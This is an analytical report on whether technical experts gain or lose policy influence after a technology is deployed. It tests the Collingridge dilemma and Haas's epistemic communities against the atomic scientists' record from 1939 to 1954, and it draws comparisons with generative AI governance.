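# How technical experts' influence on policy changes after a technology is deployed

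## How to tell whether experts have influence, and why deployment might change it

People who create a new technology, and scientists who study its effects, often try to shape the rules for its use. After the Second World War, physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their experiments with DNA while they worked out safety rules. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI researchers have testified to legislatures, signed open letters, and pressured their employers. Only some of these efforts changed what governments and companies did.

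Timing may explain part of the difference. Experts may have more say while a technology is still in the laboratory than once people use and depend on it. The reverse is also possible, since a technology in wide use causes accidents and side effects that officials need experts to explain.

In this report, a builder is someone whose technical work helped create a technology or keeps it running and improving. An outside expert has the knowledge to judge a technology's effects but did not build it and does not work for its owner. Deployment is the point at which a technology enters real use outside the laboratory. Experts have leverage when they can change a decision because the decision-maker needs something they can give or withhold. They have influence when a decision differs from what it would have been without them. Experts may have leverage but never use it, and a decision may go their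 way even though they had no influence on it.

Deployment also changes the status quo, meaning what continues if nobody makes a new decision. By default, a technology stays in the laboratory until it is deployed and stays in use afterwards. The status quo therefore helps experts who ask for restraint before deployment, but afterwards they have to argue for changing it. The technology's spread helps experts who want governments to leave it alone.

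### Where leverage comes from

Experts can hold at least six things that a decision-maker needs:

- Labour that is hard to replace. Builders can resign, strike or refuse a particular task. Outside experts have no such labour to withhold.
- Knowledge that others lack. Officials who cannot work out what a policy would do have to ask someone who can.
- Control over design. Builders settle many details before managers or officials know that there is a choice to make.
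- An official advisory seat. Officials choose who sits in it, and they may not choose independent people. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry.
- Public trust. A politician may want a respected scientist's approval, or may fear the scientist's criticism.
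- The ability to produce new evidence, such as a measurement that shows an unsuspected harm.

Deployment can remove experts' leverage, most clearly when that leverage comes from their labour. Suppose a company's product earns $10 million a month once it is on sale. Its engineers want a safety feature that would cost $40 million, and they threaten to stop work unless the company adds it. Replacements would need twelve months to learn the job. If the company cares only about money, it will give in whenever a stoppage would cost it more than $40 million.

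If the engineers stop work while the product is unfinished, its launch is delayed by a year and the company loses $120 million in earnings, so it gives in. Once the product is finished and can run without them, a stoppage doesn't interrupt sales. The company loses only some small improvements, worth perhaps $2.4 million over the year, so it refuses, and the engineers lose their salaries without getting what they asked for.

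Some products, though, lose their value unless someone keeps rebuilding them, because rivals improve or attackers find new weaknesses. Suppose monthly earnings fall by another $1 million in each month of the stoppage. The company loses $1 million in the first month, $2 million in the second, and so on until its earnings reach zero in the tenth month and stay there. It loses $75 million over the year, so it gives in, even though the product stayed on sale throughout.

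The result depends heavily on how long replacement takes. If new engineers could learn the job in three months, the stoppage would cost $30 million before launch and $6 million for the product that needs constant rebuilding, and the company would refuse in both cases. Replacement time therefore matters for predictions about the power of AI staff. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that skilled AI staff are scarce and that their power will only grow. But in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models of their time) signed a letter in which, according to the think tank IFP's summary, they said these companies are close to fully automating AI research. If software could do the rebuilding, replacement time would shrink towards zero.

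The example also keeps the cost of the safety feature at $40 million throughout. Deployment often raises that cost, because the owner must alter equipment that customers have already bought. If the feature cost $100 million, the company that constantly rebuilds its product would refuse too.

### The case for decline

The rising cost of changing a technology is half of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. He expected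 the most trouble from technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure, and his case studies included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

Besides money, another obstacle is the groups that form around a deployed technology and have an interest in its continuing, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. The political theorist Langdon Winner described a similar process in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), published the same year as Collingridge's book. He argued that people have by far the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology, and that they lose it as choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit.

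One of Winner's examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it, and breeders produced tougher tomatoes that could survive its handling. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. By then, a critic of the machine faced farms that had already bought it, and many of the growers who might have objected had left the business.

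By this argument, experts' advice comes either too early to be convincing or too late to be easily acted on. Deployment can also weaken agreements among the experts themselves. A moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a line of research or use, binds only those who accept it, and deployment brings in customers, competitors and governments who never did. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), a historical essay on nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and the lie detector, concludes that researchers' voluntary moratoria have rarely if ever been enough, especially once a technology has left the laboratory.

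Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He advised societies to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply and to keep alternatives available. The record since 1980 is also better than the starkest version of the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that rules often lag behind a technology and then catch up. Countries made cars cleaner, for example, only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Winner also thought that a society could still argue over a technology's specific features after accepting it, as with the electronic sorters that engineers later added to the harvester.

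The argument also has a gap, because Collingridge wrote about society's control over technology rather than experts' share in that control. In his dilemma, control gets harder while knowledge improves, and knowledge is what experts have to offer. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that many risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) became apparent only after wide deployment. By the dilemma's logic, an expert on those risks can tell a government more now than before ChatGPT was released.

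### The case for persistence

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, explained why officials might turn to experts late. Decision-makers do not always notice the limits of their understanding, and they often seek help only after a crisis or shock. Experts can also cause the shock by publishing a finding that reaches the news and puts officials under pressure to act.

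Haas focused on epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals recognised as authorities in their field. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. A whole profession does not qualify, because its members may want different policies. Interest groups do not qualify either, because Haas did not expect their members to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, as he expected members of an epistemic community to do.

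A community of experts can keep its influence by taking official posts, which outlast the emergency that created them. Its members join advisory bodies, regulatory agencies and the staff of international organisations, where they draft background papers and decide which options look workable. Haas, who used the treaties to protect the ozone layer as one of his cases, thought that such a group would stay in place until later crises cast doubt on its ability to advise.

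His own survey of earlier research gives some reason for caution. Earlier studies had found that scientists had at best a slight and short-lived effect on American policy and regulation. Leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Research on informal alliances between officials of different countries had found that these links weakened as an issue became more prominent and high politics took over. This last finding counts against the case for persistence, because a visible disaster makes an issue prominent. It may involve experts in the decisions, but also many people with more power than they have.

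The evidence for the idea is also thinner than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Researchers can learn from a single case how experts succeed, but not how often they fail.

Lasting influence is also not always good. Collingridge thought that experts tended to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work. Genus and Stirling recall his example of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. That expert's influence after deployment helped keep a harmful product in use.

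### What each side predicts

If experts' influence declines with deployment, they should win their largest concessions early. Afterwards, they should win only changes that impose little burden or that some powerful group already wanted. Threats to withhold labour should also stop working, except where the product needs constant rebuilding. It would count against this view if experts won a burdensome restriction decades after deployment, despite strong opposition.

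If experts keep their influence after deployment, it should rise after a visible accident or an alarming discovery and last longest where experts hold official posts. This view would be weaker if officials were no more willing to listen to experts after disasters, or if advisers kept their posts for years while every important decision went against their advice.

Both views could be right about different kinds of leverage. Builders might lose the leverage their labour gives them while outside experts gain leverage from new evidence.

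### A test of influence

Experts may get what they asked for simply because someone more powerful wanted the same thing, or they may lose but still change the final compromise. To tell these situations apart, it helps to know what the experts asked for, what the decision-makers decided, who else wanted that outcome, and what would probably have happened without the experts.

Haas recommended much the same procedure: trace what the experts did, identify plausible outcomes that their actions ruled out, and look for rival explanations. He also advised comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and comparing the years when they were active with the years before and after.

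The lie detector, or polygraph, shows why all four questions are necessary. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts how John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, tried out his version on a real theft in 1921. Scientists repeatedly asked for limits on its use in court, and courts largely kept it out. After the 1922 trial of James Frye, a federal court ruled that scientific evidence was admissible only if scientists generally accepted its methods. But judges also feared that evidence that looked objective would sway juries, so they might well have excluded the polygraph even without the scientists' requests. The scientists' clearest effect came later, through the general acceptance rule, which made their opinion count, and through a 2003 report by the US National Academies, which the essay credits with a crucial role in keeping polygraphs out of courtrooms.

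Outside the courts, the same scientific doubts had little effect for decades. Unlike judges, who needed the scientists' opinion to apply their own rule, employers could use the polygraph without it. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that employers outside the federal government gave more than a million polygraph tests a year to screen people for jobs.

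No one can be certain what would have happened without the experts. The best evidence is usually what officials were planning before the experts spoke, or what a similar government did without them.

### When each technology came into use

The test also requires a deployment date. The table gives one for each technology, along with the position of the experts who tried to influence its use.

| Technology | Deployment | Experts concerned |
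|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | August 1945, with the bombing of Hiroshima | Builders at first, later outside experts as well |
| Recombinant DNA (joining genetic material from different sources) | 1982, when genetically engineered human insulin went on sale | Builders |
| Cryptography for the general public | 1991, with the free encryption program PGP; web browsers and phones followed | Mostly builders |
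| CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans) | Early 1930s, as refrigerants | Mainly outside experts |
| Social media | 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public | Both |
| Generative AI | November 2022, with ChatGPT | Both |

Some of these deployment dates are debatable. Armies and banks used encryption long before 1991, and biotechnology companies existed before 1982. With an earlier date, a success we count as before deployment could count as after it, so a conclusion that depends on a difference of a few years is weak.

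CFCs differ from the other cases because the warnings came mainly from outsiders. Industry had used the chemicals on a large scale for decades when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found in the 1970s that CFCs could destroy ozone. Neither chemist worked for the manufacturers, so neither could withhold labour from them. The case is therefore useful for studying the effect of new evidence after deployment, but not for studying how the influence of a technology's builders changes.

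Recombinant DNA also needs care as an example, because the biologists' early success may owe as much to the research setting as to good timing. The feared harm would have come from the experiments themselves, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that research is unusually easy to control because public agencies pay for much of it and the researchers form a small, close network.

Comparisons with AI have further limits, which scholars have discussed at length in the case of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and these works repeatedly note the same differences. AI is software and hard to monitor, whereas bombs require physical materials. AI also develops faster. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Finally, there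 is no agreement about AI's dangers like the one about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima.

Other problems would remain even if the technologies were more alike. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the experts, they have only one nuclear age to study, and the surviving records may be biased. Hatz adds that AI may be changing so quickly that the most relevant comparison changes before researchers have finished studying it.

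Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy as a source of concepts, a warning against approaches that failed, and a way to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely similar. The defence is reasonable, but Hatz reviewed only writings that made recommendations for AI, which favours the analogy because authors who found nothing to learn from it were less likely to be included. A historical warning also applies to AI only if the cause of the earlier failure is present there too. If the bomb's builders lost leverage because the government no longer needed them, the lesson applies to AI researchers only to the extent that their companies could also do without them.

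## The scientists who built the atomic bomb, 1944–1954

The American government rejected most of what the scientists who built the atomic bomb asked for. Several of these rejections came before Hiroshima, while the government still needed the scientists' work, so deployment cannot explain them. The scientists' clearest success came in the year after the bomb was first used.

### Keeping fission secret

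In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to think a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, with each atom struck by a neutron releasing more neutrons to strike other atoms. By 1935 he was urging physicists in Britain to share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few friendly countries. He feared they would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", an early version of the Collingridge dilemma. As Spencer Weart relates in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

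At the end of 1938, scientists in Europe discovered that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard, by now in New York, asked laboratories in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to follow the majority. Szilard and his friends then won over several British and American physicists and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them.

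The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which refused in April 1939. The French doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees. A mistaken news release also led them to believe that the Americans had already announced the crucial finding. Their next paper estimated that each split nucleus released three to four neutrons, and prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

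Much the same plan worked a year later, when Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors in June 1940 to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee was holding back all sensitive American results. By then Fermi had agreed to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German physicists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a material they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But according to Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on fission had become scarce and took this as confirmation that the subject had military importance.

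The war explains much of the change in physicists' willingness to censor themselves between 1939 and 1940. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the self-censorship scheme six months earlier. The physicists also didn't need permission, because an admiral at a government meeting had suggested that they censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Researchers and editors therefore made the decision on their own.

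### Requests before Hiroshima

In 1942, the U.S. government brought nuclear research together in the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. From then on, officials, rather than the scientists themselves, decided what scientists could publish and how much they could know about one another's work.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, arrived in 1943 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer's staff were designing the bomb. He wanted the American and British leaders to tell the Soviet Union about it early and seek international control while the three countries were still allies. He reached President Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, as Vannevar Bush recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference*. Roosevelt showed interest, but Winston Churchill vetoed the idea (von Hippel, 2024, *Not just Oppenheimer*). In September 1944 the two leaders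 refused to inform the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities in a signed note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). Churchill told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined".

Official advisers could be left out too. Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, complained in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt had discussed post-war nuclear policy with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied it. The only technical adviser present was Churchill's adviser, Lord Cherwell.

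The next request came from the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, where physicists had achieved the first controlled chain reaction. The political scientist John Mark Hansen explains in *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, published in The Atlantic, that the main work had moved to other sites by 1943. The Chicago scientists therefore had time to think about how the government would use the bomb, but little work left that they could refuse to do.

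On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later seven Chicago scientists responded in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before United Nations representatives. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for any agreement on control. They also argued that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should want it to start late, and that other countries would start in earnest once they knew the bomb worked. They expected a rival to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

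James Franck, who chaired the group, took the report to Washington, where an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, attached a note criticising it for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. Historians don't know whether Stimson saw the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

Stimson's committee consulted four senior scientists: Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi. They replied on 16 June 1945, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that they had no special competence in political or military problems. Von Hippel objects that the committee had asked them only whether a demonstration could end the war, not what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack.

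The four men's advice matched what happened, but that is poor evidence of influence, because the committee had reached its conclusion two weeks earlier. They had also made a new request, that the government tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and invite their suggestions for cooperation. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Oppenheimer was outraged, according to *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity* (Borghi, 2019).

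Szilard made the last attempt, with a petition to Truman. In the spring he had taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it to Truman. An early version of the petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use the bomb in the war at all, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. Szilard then softened the request to attract more support. He and 69 colleagues signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them.

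The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes what happened to Szilard's petition. Military authorities stopped it from circulating at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, and therefore through him. He held it until August, an assistant to Stimson then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

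Groves also had the Chicago scientists polled. *Unexpected Opposition*, a history of the episode, reports that only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in the most effective military manner, while 46 percent preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Someone then presented the figures as showing that 87 percent favoured military use of some kind.

Two later lists in the government's files sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and many could not get the security clearance they needed to keep working with nuclear weapons.

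Hardly any of these scientists threatened to withhold their labour before the bomb was finished, although that may be when builders have the most influence. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in 1944 after he learned that Germany had no serious bomb project, and von Hippel calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Most of the others had joined because they feared a German bomb, and when Germany surrendered in May 1945 the American bomb was almost ready. They also could not appeal to the public without breaking secrecy. Groves's rules kept many workers from knowing that they were building a bomb, so anyone trying to organise them could approach only a small part of the workforce.

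### Civilian control and its price

After Hiroshima made the bomb public, the scientists still weren't immediately free to discuss policy. On 30 August 1945, staff at Los Alamos formed the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, which soon wrote a statement calling for international control and warning of an arms race. Only three of about 300 scientists refused to sign, according to Borghi. Oppenheimer sent the statement to the War Department and consented when the department classified it.

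In October 1945, the scientists began opposing a bill drafted by the War Department and sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. The bill would have put atomic energy under a powerful commission on which military officers could serve, and it set harsh penalties for security breaches. Truman urged Congress to pass it, and May allowed only one day of hearings.

The bill divided the scientists by seniority. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass it quickly. Oppenheimer cared most about international control and wanted domestic legislation out of the way. Younger scientists feared that the bill would extend military secrecy even to university research. They sent delegates to Washington from the project's main sites and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural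 Business of a Scientist*, found that only six of the 23 delegates at the federation's office that November were 35 or older. None of the laboratory leaders who already advised the government took part.

The newcomers had only a small office and one secretary, but they attracted a great deal of public curiosity. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they briefed members of Congress, wrote for the press and gained the support of the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation. May agreed to a second day of hearings, where Szilard and a colleague testified that the bill would keep young scientists out of nuclear research. This warning gave scientists some leverage as workers, because the government wanted more bombs and would need people to build them.

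Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a bill to create a commission of five full-time civilians, which would also take custody of the weapons. *The McMahon Bill*, an account of the bill's passage, records that Groves opposed it. Congress gave the armed forces a liaison committee but kept the civilian commission, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army at the start of 1947.

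The evidence that the scientists changed this decision is unusually good, because the government's earlier plan is on record and the president had endorsed it. Other factors contributed: May's haste annoyed people, the bill had skipped the usual review by other departments, and one of Truman's advisers criticised it. But the scientists turned a bill meant for quick passage into a public controversy.

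The Act also brought severe secrecy. It made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", meaning classified from the start until an official released them. Borghi reports that many of the Los Alamos scientists who had fought the May-Johnson bill came to see the Act as an unsatisfactory substitute because of its security rules. The born-secret provision supports their view, although the National WWII Museum says that the Act relaxed the limits on sharing nuclear research. Drueding explains that Congress tightened the bill that became the Act during 1946 as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and that scientists who objected to the changes faced suggestions that they might be spies.

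Such suspicions helped end the movement. From 1947, scientists who had been active in it had growing trouble getting security clearances. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused Edward Condon, a physicist who had advised McMahon's committee, of associating with spies. It never proved anything, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. The FBI and the House committee also smeared members of the Federation through selective leaks, and officials often cited national security to deny the members' lawyers the relevant documents. Scientists in the movement also received internal memos telling them to separate their political opinions from scientific fact. By 1950 the movement had almost shut down.

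Persecution was only one cause of the scientists' loss of influence. Von Hippel writes that their influence was already fading as the public lost interest and the scientists went back to research and teaching. The Federation's strength had come from hundreds of people giving up their time during one legislative fight, and few of them wanted to become full-time lobbyists.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the Baruch Plan

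Most of these scientists cared more about international control than civilian control, and Oppenheimer gave them a promising way to influence it. Early in 1946, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson headed a committee to prepare an American proposal for the United Nations. He appointed a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, a government administrator. Oppenheimer, the board's only physicist, persuaded the other members, including a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto, to adopt a plan based on Bohr's ideas.

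The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have created an international Atomic Development Authority to run every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. Countries would have given up part of their sovereignty. In return, no national government would have controlled the materials for a bomb.

Byrnes then persuaded Truman to appoint the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal. Baruch reduced the authority's powers and let the United States keep a stockpile of bombs. He also added punishments for violators and demanded that the Soviet Union give up its veto over these punishments. Borghi cites historians who point out that both Baruch and Byrnes sat on the board of a mining company with large uranium interests, which the original plan threatened. Oppenheimer predicted that the Soviets would reject the new version and that Americans would treat the rejection as proof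 of warlike intentions. The Soviet government rejected it, and the talks collapsed.

Oppenheimer had shaped a draft, which the president's representative then rewrote, but the original plan might well have failed too. Stalin had made the Soviet bomb a top priority after Hiroshima, and Oppenheimer came to think that the close cooperation the plan required would contradict the Soviet leaders' belief in inevitable conflict with capitalism. The scientists could at most have changed the American offer, and agreement also depended on the Soviet government, which none of them advised.

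### The hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Act gave scientists a permanent official role through the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired the committee from 1947 to 1952. Its hardest question was whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which would release energy by fusing light atoms and could be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

For four years after the war, US policy largely followed the advice of scientists who opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. In September 1945 Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Lawrence advised against a major effort to build it. Their official report gave no moral reasons, although Compton wrote privately that the four would rather lose a war than win it by using such a weapon. Most of the money and staff went to ordinary fission bombs. That changed after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949,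 when Teller, Lawrence and their allies in Congress and the Air Force pressed for a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb.

The General Advisory Committee met at the end of October 1949 and recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. Its members doubted the bomb would work soon or be cheaper than existing weapons. They thought a large stock of fission bombs would deter the Soviet Union just as well, and that the new bomb was too powerful for any reasonable military target. This time Oppenheimer and most of his colleagues also made the moral argument, calling the hydrogen bomb "a weapon of genocide".

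The Atomic Energy Commission backed them by three votes to two. Truman then referred the question to Lilienthal, who opposed the programme, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who favoured it, and Acheson, by now Secretary of State. Acheson met Oppenheimer but was not persuaded. He later wrote that the American people would not have tolerated a delay in nuclear research. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the programme would go ahead.

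A simple theory about deployment does not easily explain this defeat. Fission bombs were in use, but nobody had yet found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, so the status quo favoured the scientists who wanted restraint. They were also the official advisers, and the commission had voted their way. Haas's idea that a shock makes officials turn to experts fits only partly, because the Soviet test led officials to consult the advisers but also made their answer politically unacceptable. Truman could reject the committee's advice without acting against scientific opinion as a whole, because other experts of similar standing were ready to give the opposite advice.

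Teller argued that Oppenheimer had slowed work on the hydrogen bomb by discouraging other scientists from joining it. If so, Oppenheimer used the project's need for scientists as leverage. Hans Bethe, who had also worked at Los Alamos, replied that the successful design of 1951 came from a series of accidents, and that harder work would probably not have produced it sooner. Borghi treats the question as unsettled but credits Oppenheimer with keeping Los Alamos focused on fission bombs in the late 1940s. Any power he had to discourage recruits mattered less after 1952, when a second weapons laboratory opened away from his influence. Teller had sought Air Force and congressional support for it.

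### Smaller bombs for the battlefield

Borghi concludes that Oppenheimer failed on international control and the hydrogen bomb but succeeded with tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller bombs for use against armies. In 1946 Oppenheimer told Truman that atomic weapons were overwhelmingly effective against cities. By 1948 he disliked the Air Force's plans so much that he was promoting battlefield weapons as an alternative. One Air Force plan called for dropping 50 bombs, nearly the whole American stockpile, on 20 Soviet cities.

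Oppenheimer made the case for smaller bombs through an unusual number of official panels, some advising the Atomic Energy Commission and others the armed forces. Few officers knew what these bombs could do. Walter Whitman, a colleague on the General Advisory Committee, later testified that Oppenheimer had "educated" practically all of them. In 1951 Oppenheimer drafted the chapter on nuclear weapons for Project Vista, a study of how to defend Western Europe. The army published a manual on tactical nuclear weapons that year, and thousands of these weapons were later kept in Europe for most of the Cold War.

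Borghi calls Oppenheimer's influence decisive, which is probably too strong. The army and navy had their own reason to want tactical nuclear weapons, because city bombing gave the leading role, and much of the money, to the Air Force. Spending during the Korean War then funded a large expansion of the stockpile. Truman approved more tactical weapons before the Vista study was finished, and the Air Force suppressed the study. Whitman was also speaking at a hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty, where evidence that Oppenheimer had helped the armed forces counted in his favour. The case for Oppenheimer's influence is strongest for 1948 and 1949, when he and a few colleagues knew what was technically possible and most officers did not.

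The policy also failed to achieve his aim. He had proposed battlefield weapons as an alternative to hydrogen bombs and to destroying cities, but the government built both kinds of weapon and kept planning to bomb cities.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer's opponents used his advice on the hydrogen bomb against him. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance over 24 allegations. Many concerned his links with Communists before and during the war. In the letter of charges, Kenneth Nichols, the commission's general manager, also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb after Truman had approved it and of persuading other scientists not to work on it. As an army officer in 1945, Nichols had passed Szilard's petition up to Groves.

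Oppenheimer asked for a hearing, which took place in April and May 1954. The board voted two to one to revoke his clearance, and on 29 June the commission agreed, four to one. He had already left the General Advisory Committee, but the decision ended his work as a government adviser.

When the government revoked an adviser's security clearance, the adviser lost both a committee seat and access to current nuclear information. Because the law kept that information secret by default, the adviser could no longer learn about new weapons or check what officials said about them. Anyone who still had a clearance could see that giving unwelcome advice might mean losing it.

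The hearing's effect on other scientists' willingness to speak is harder to establish. Many scientists protested and thought the decision reduced the value and influence of expert advice, according to Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026). The American Physical Society had prepared one statement for each possible outcome and published much of the critical one after the board's vote. These records show what scientists feared, but they don't show how many advisers later kept quiet. Scientists did later gain new posts close to the White House, including on the President's Science Advisory Committee.

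### Who changed decisions, and when

The analysts Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that only decision-makers reliably affect decisions. Much of this history fits their thesis. Churchill could veto Bohr's idea, Groves could hold back a petition, and Baruch could rewrite a plan that Oppenheimer had spent weeks promoting. The physicists' most effective act of restraint before Hiroshima, the censorship of 1940, worked because they controlled the journals and so made the decision themselves.

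The Atomic Energy Act is the clearest exception to the thesis. The young scientists held no office, yet they defeated a bill supported by the president, the War Department and their own most famous colleagues. But the thesis is about what works *reliably*, and one such victory among many defeats is compatible with it. Oppenheimer's success with tactical weapons is harder to classify. He had no authority to order bombs, but he knew things that the people with that authority didn't. If his success makes him a decision-maker, the thesis is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. If he was only an adviser, his success is a second, weaker exception.

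Other writers credit the scientists with much more. Hansen argues that the system the scientists fostered helped to make Hiroshima and Nagasaki the only uses of nuclear weapons in war. Weart, in an essay based on a 2016 talk, concedes that the campaign for international control failed, but thinks that scientists contributed significantly to preventing nuclear war. Neither essay identifies a decision against using the bomb that resulted from scientists' advice, and fear of retaliation is an obvious rival explanation for why it has not been used since. The case for the scientists' influence is much stronger on civilian control, because historians can trace the legislation from the War Department's draft bill to the law that replaced it.

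Before 1945, scientists had more success in starting the bomb project than in limiting the bomb's use. Szilard helped draft the letter that Albert Einstein sent Roosevelt in August 1939. The government set up a uranium committee in response, but it had done almost nothing by the following spring.

The scientists' influence as a force for restraint peaked between October 1945 and August 1946, after the bomb's first use. They could finally speak in public, and politicians wanted to meet the people who had built the weapon. Wartime arrangements could not continue indefinitely, so Congress had to pass some law, and the scientists did not need to persuade it to take up the subject. None of these advantages lasted beyond the Atomic Energy Act. Oppenheimer kept his private influence for several more years, but he lost the argument over the hydrogen bomb within months of the first Soviet atomic test.

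This timing is evidence against the view that the people who build a technology win their largest concessions before it is deployed. It is weaker evidence that deployment itself helped the scientists, because the war ended within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. Even if nobody had dropped the bomb, peace would have loosened some wartime secrecy and forced Congress to consider the future of the Manhattan Project.

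## Nuclear scientists as advisers and critics after 1954

Oppenheimer lost his place as a government adviser in 1954. Less than four years later, a committee of physicists and other scientists was meeting regularly in the White House. By then, thousands of nuclear weapons were in service, and scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about how to test them and whether to build defences against them.

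### Sputnik and the President's Science Advisory Committee

The scientists began to regain influence before Sputnik. In March 1954, weeks before the Oppenheimer hearing opened, President Eisenhower met a little-known scientific committee attached to the Office of Defense Mobilization. The meeting led to a 42-member study of surprise attack under James Killian, the president of MIT. Garwin (2012), in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*, credits the study's members with originating the U-2 spy plane and the first photographic satellites. Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb test and later served on the committee.

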